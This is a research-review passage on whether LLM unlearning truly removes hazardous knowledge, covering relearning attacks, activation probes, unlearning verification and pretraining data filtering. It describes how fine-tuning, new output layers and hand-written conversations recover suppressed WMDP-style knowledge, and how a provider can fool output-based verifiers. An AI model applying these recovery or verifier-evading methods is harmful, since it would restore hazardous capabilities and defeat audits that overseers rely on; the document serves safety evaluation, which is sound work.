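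Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt can carry knowledge from one model to another. They trained a small model on the answers, tuned a prompt on that model, and gave the prompt to a copy that hadn't been trained on the answers. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, and they conclude that the prompt carried knowledge to it. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the prompt drew out knowledge the copy already had.

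Test results also depend on the form of the question. With one attack prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when it had to choose a letter but 26.3 percent when it had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several formats and stating how much information an attack could have supplied.

*BLUR* (2025) found that training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler slightly improved some unlearned models' answers about the removed subject, while training on closely related text improved them more. The filler contains nothing about that subject, so reteaching can't explain the improvement it produced.

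### Methods that resist relearning

Several newer methods are designed to withstand relearning. After removing facts on five topics, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained the model on two of them and tested it with 60 questions on the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's attack to compare models that had appeared to forget equally well, and found that its added technique consistently reduced how much knowledge the attack recovered.

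Low recovery has several possible explanations besides removal. The attack may have been too weak. By trying a wider range of training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model designed to resist fine-tuning. The unlearning may also have damaged the model so badly that it can't learn much of anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures changes in the model's internal structure for both the target subject and general material, to distinguish resistance to relearning from general damage. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a modest amount of relearning raised WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a newer version of RMU.

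The best comparison is a model retrained without the hazardous data, where retraining is practical. *UNO* (2025) used small image generators, which take little compute to retrain. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models relearned the missing category less readily than a model that had never seen it. On photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model relearned more readily than the retrained one, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. The models' behavior immediately after unlearning did not indicate which result would follow.

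### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for knowledge that never reaches the output. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) ask how much the activations reveal about whether a text belongs to the set the model was supposed to forget. The answer is at most 1 bit per text, as with any membership test. They divide the information in the original model's activations into a part that the unlearned model has lost and a part that it still shares with the original, which they call residual knowledge.

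They estimate the shared part by training a simple classifier on each model's activations and pushing the two classifiers to make the same predictions. A better classifier might extract more, so the estimate is a lower bound. They ran the audit on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. The table gives their TOFU results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Bits removed | Residual bits |
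|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raising the loss) | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference (the same, plus normal training on other data) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO (training against the unwanted answers) | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the data | – | 0.002 |

The retrained model's figure is reassuring because it means the classifiers detect almost no residual knowledge when there is none. Residual knowledge also predicted successful attacks better than a standard membership test did. For fine-tuning attacks, its correlation with attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for the membership test.

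The individual figures are rough, however. The two columns should add up to the same total for every method, because the original model is the same each time, but the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The audit also measures how well a classifier can tell that a text was in the training data, rather than how much of its content remains. RMU has the lowest residual figure, yet Deeb and Roger's retraining restored most of the birthdays that RMU had suppressed. Unlearning could also cause a model to produce unusual outputs on the deleted texts, which a classifier could use to recognize them even if their content were gone.

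*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the content, and first proves that a model's outputs can reveal almost none of the information in its activations. The last layer of a language model turns activations into token probabilities. If that layer barely responds to changes in the activations along some direction, information stored along that direction hardly affects the output. Suppose the hidden answer is a bell-curve signal with variance 1, the noise along that direction has variance 0.01, and the layer's sensitivity to that direction is 0.01. The theorem implies that the activations contain at least 3.3 bits about the answer, while the next token contains at most 0.00014 bits. This is possible in principle for any model, so the question is whether unlearning methods cause it in practice.

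One study checked for remaining knowledge by training a new output layer on the activations at each depth of an unlearned model. It used 80 percent of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten for training and the other 20 percent for testing. When asked a question from a news article whose answer was 2005, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a new output layer attached a few layers earlier answered 2005. On free-form versions of the WMDP biology questions, three methods brought the harmful content of the model's own answers close to zero, but the new output layers still recovered a substantial amount. RMU did better than two of those methods on multiple-choice questions but leaked more under this test, even though Li and colleagues' simpler probes had found little.

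Training an output layer on some of the forgotten answers could help it produce others, just as relearning can. TOFU is especially vulnerable to this problem because its 400 questions concern only 20 authors, so a question about an author's birthplace may help with one about the same author's native language. The news and WMDP results are less vulnerable, but a probe result is still most convincing when compared with the result of the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge.

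Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to make such probes fail. After relearning, the overlap between its output and the deleted news articles rose from 0.9 to 26.8 on a scale of 100. This was lower than the 39.5 of the next best method, but the model could still regain much of the text. Probes detect only what a prompt activates, so the weights may hold knowledge that the tested prompts don't reach.

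### Evidence that the provider controls

Many audits can use only a model's outputs, which the provider controls. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider can make outputs pass the usual checks while leaving the internal representations of the supposedly deleted data unchanged. In tests on image classifiers, such outputs deceived existing verifiers about 97 percent of the time when the request was to delete a whole category and about 98 percent when it was to delete individual images.

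They propose checking activations instead. Their verifier runs the original and unlearned models on the deleted data and on similar retained data. It measures four kinds of change between the models, including changes in which internal units respond most strongly and which other examples a given example most resembles. The unlearned model passes only if at least two of the four changes are larger for the deleted data than for the retained data, by a margin that random relabeling would rarely produce. The verifier was right 98.9 percent of the time for categories and 94.9 percent for individual images, and it rejected more than 99 percent of the deceptive submissions.

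This method improves on checking outputs, but it detects only that the model has changed, which doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. RMU scrambles activations on the targeted text, which is the kind of change the verifier looks for, but relearning can undo it. The verifier also needs the original model, a list of the deleted data, and a trustworthy system for reading the activations. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system reports the activations faithfully and that the provider deploys the model it submitted. An auditor of hazardous knowledge would have to establish both, and would have no complete list of the data.

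Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider should produce the evidence. The provider compares each text's log-probability under the original and unlearned models. If the drop is clearly larger for deleted texts than for retained ones, the unlearning counts as auditable. If the difference is too small, the provider widens it with further training, aiming for a drop of 6 nats (8.7 bits) per token.

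A model that had never seen a text might need 3 bits per token for ordinary prose, whereas a model that reached the target would need at least 8.7. This drop in the text's probability shows that the provider changed the model's predictions for that text, and its unnatural size marks the text as one the model was trained to avoid.

Tiwary and colleagues deal with that second problem by changing how the system answers users. The original model drafts each response, and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This improves the answers and makes the deletion harder to notice. But the original model stays in use with all its knowledge, so the scheme can't support a claim that the information is gone, though it may be useful as a record that a provider acted on a request.

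### Leaving the data out

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data before training avoids having to find the knowledge in the weights later. If F is a hazardous fact, D′ the filtered data and W the weights trained on it, then

I(F; W) ≤ I(F; D′).

Training can't add information about a hazardous fact that the data lacks, so the information in the data limits what any possible attack could extract from the weights. The data is also easier to audit, because people can search text for a fact but can't search weights for one.

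The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Training on that much hazardous text teaches the subject directly, so these figures measure how much training a model needs to learn it for the first time, a baseline that relearning tests usually lack. A filtered model could also serve as the control missing from Deeb and Roger's test on pretrained facts.

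The ceiling depends on how many hazardous documents the filter misses. Suppose 1.5 million documents discuss a hazardous subject and the filter catches 99 percent of them, leaving 15,000. A fact stated in 5,000 documents would still appear in about 50. In one set of the *Hubble* experiments, 16 copies were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to begin reciting a passage. If the filter's mistakes are independent, a fact stated in only ten documents would disappear completely about 90 percent of the time. Filtering therefore works best on rare knowledge. It doesn't stop a capable model from working out a missing fact from harmless ones.

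A verifier can claim that a filtered model was trained on a particular dataset, and that a given type of search found no statement of specified hazardous facts in it. The verifier needs access to the data, and evidence that the developer trained the model on nothing else, including in later fine-tuning. The claim covers only what is in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and Li and colleagues warn that attackers can put such information back by fine-tuning.

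Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Deeb and Roger say that filtering the data and repeating pretraining is impractical at the scale of current datasets. That is a strong objection to retraining an old model for every new concern, but a weaker objection to filtering the data for a new model that a developer is about to train anyway.

### If the weights stay private

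Suppressing knowledge may be enough when outsiders can't obtain the weights. A user who can only send prompts can't retrain the model or attach a new output layer, so they can't use knowledge that no prompt can reach. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for such closed models. They also suggest that developers could keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, which would make no sense if the goal were to destroy the knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access.

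They reply that nobody knows how to measure "hard enough". An auditor can try only some of the possible prompts, and RMU resisted many automated attacks before people broke it with hand-written conversations. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression adequate against casual users but not against a determined attacker, and they classify hazardous knowledge as a threat that calls for true forgetting.

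Keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent retraining. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, so an attacker could run something like a relearning test without having the weights. The weights could also leak, or the developer could publish them later. Anyone making a claim based on suppression therefore has to specify which kinds of access they assume and how hard the testers tried to recover the knowledge. The claim no longer holds once the access or the attacks change.
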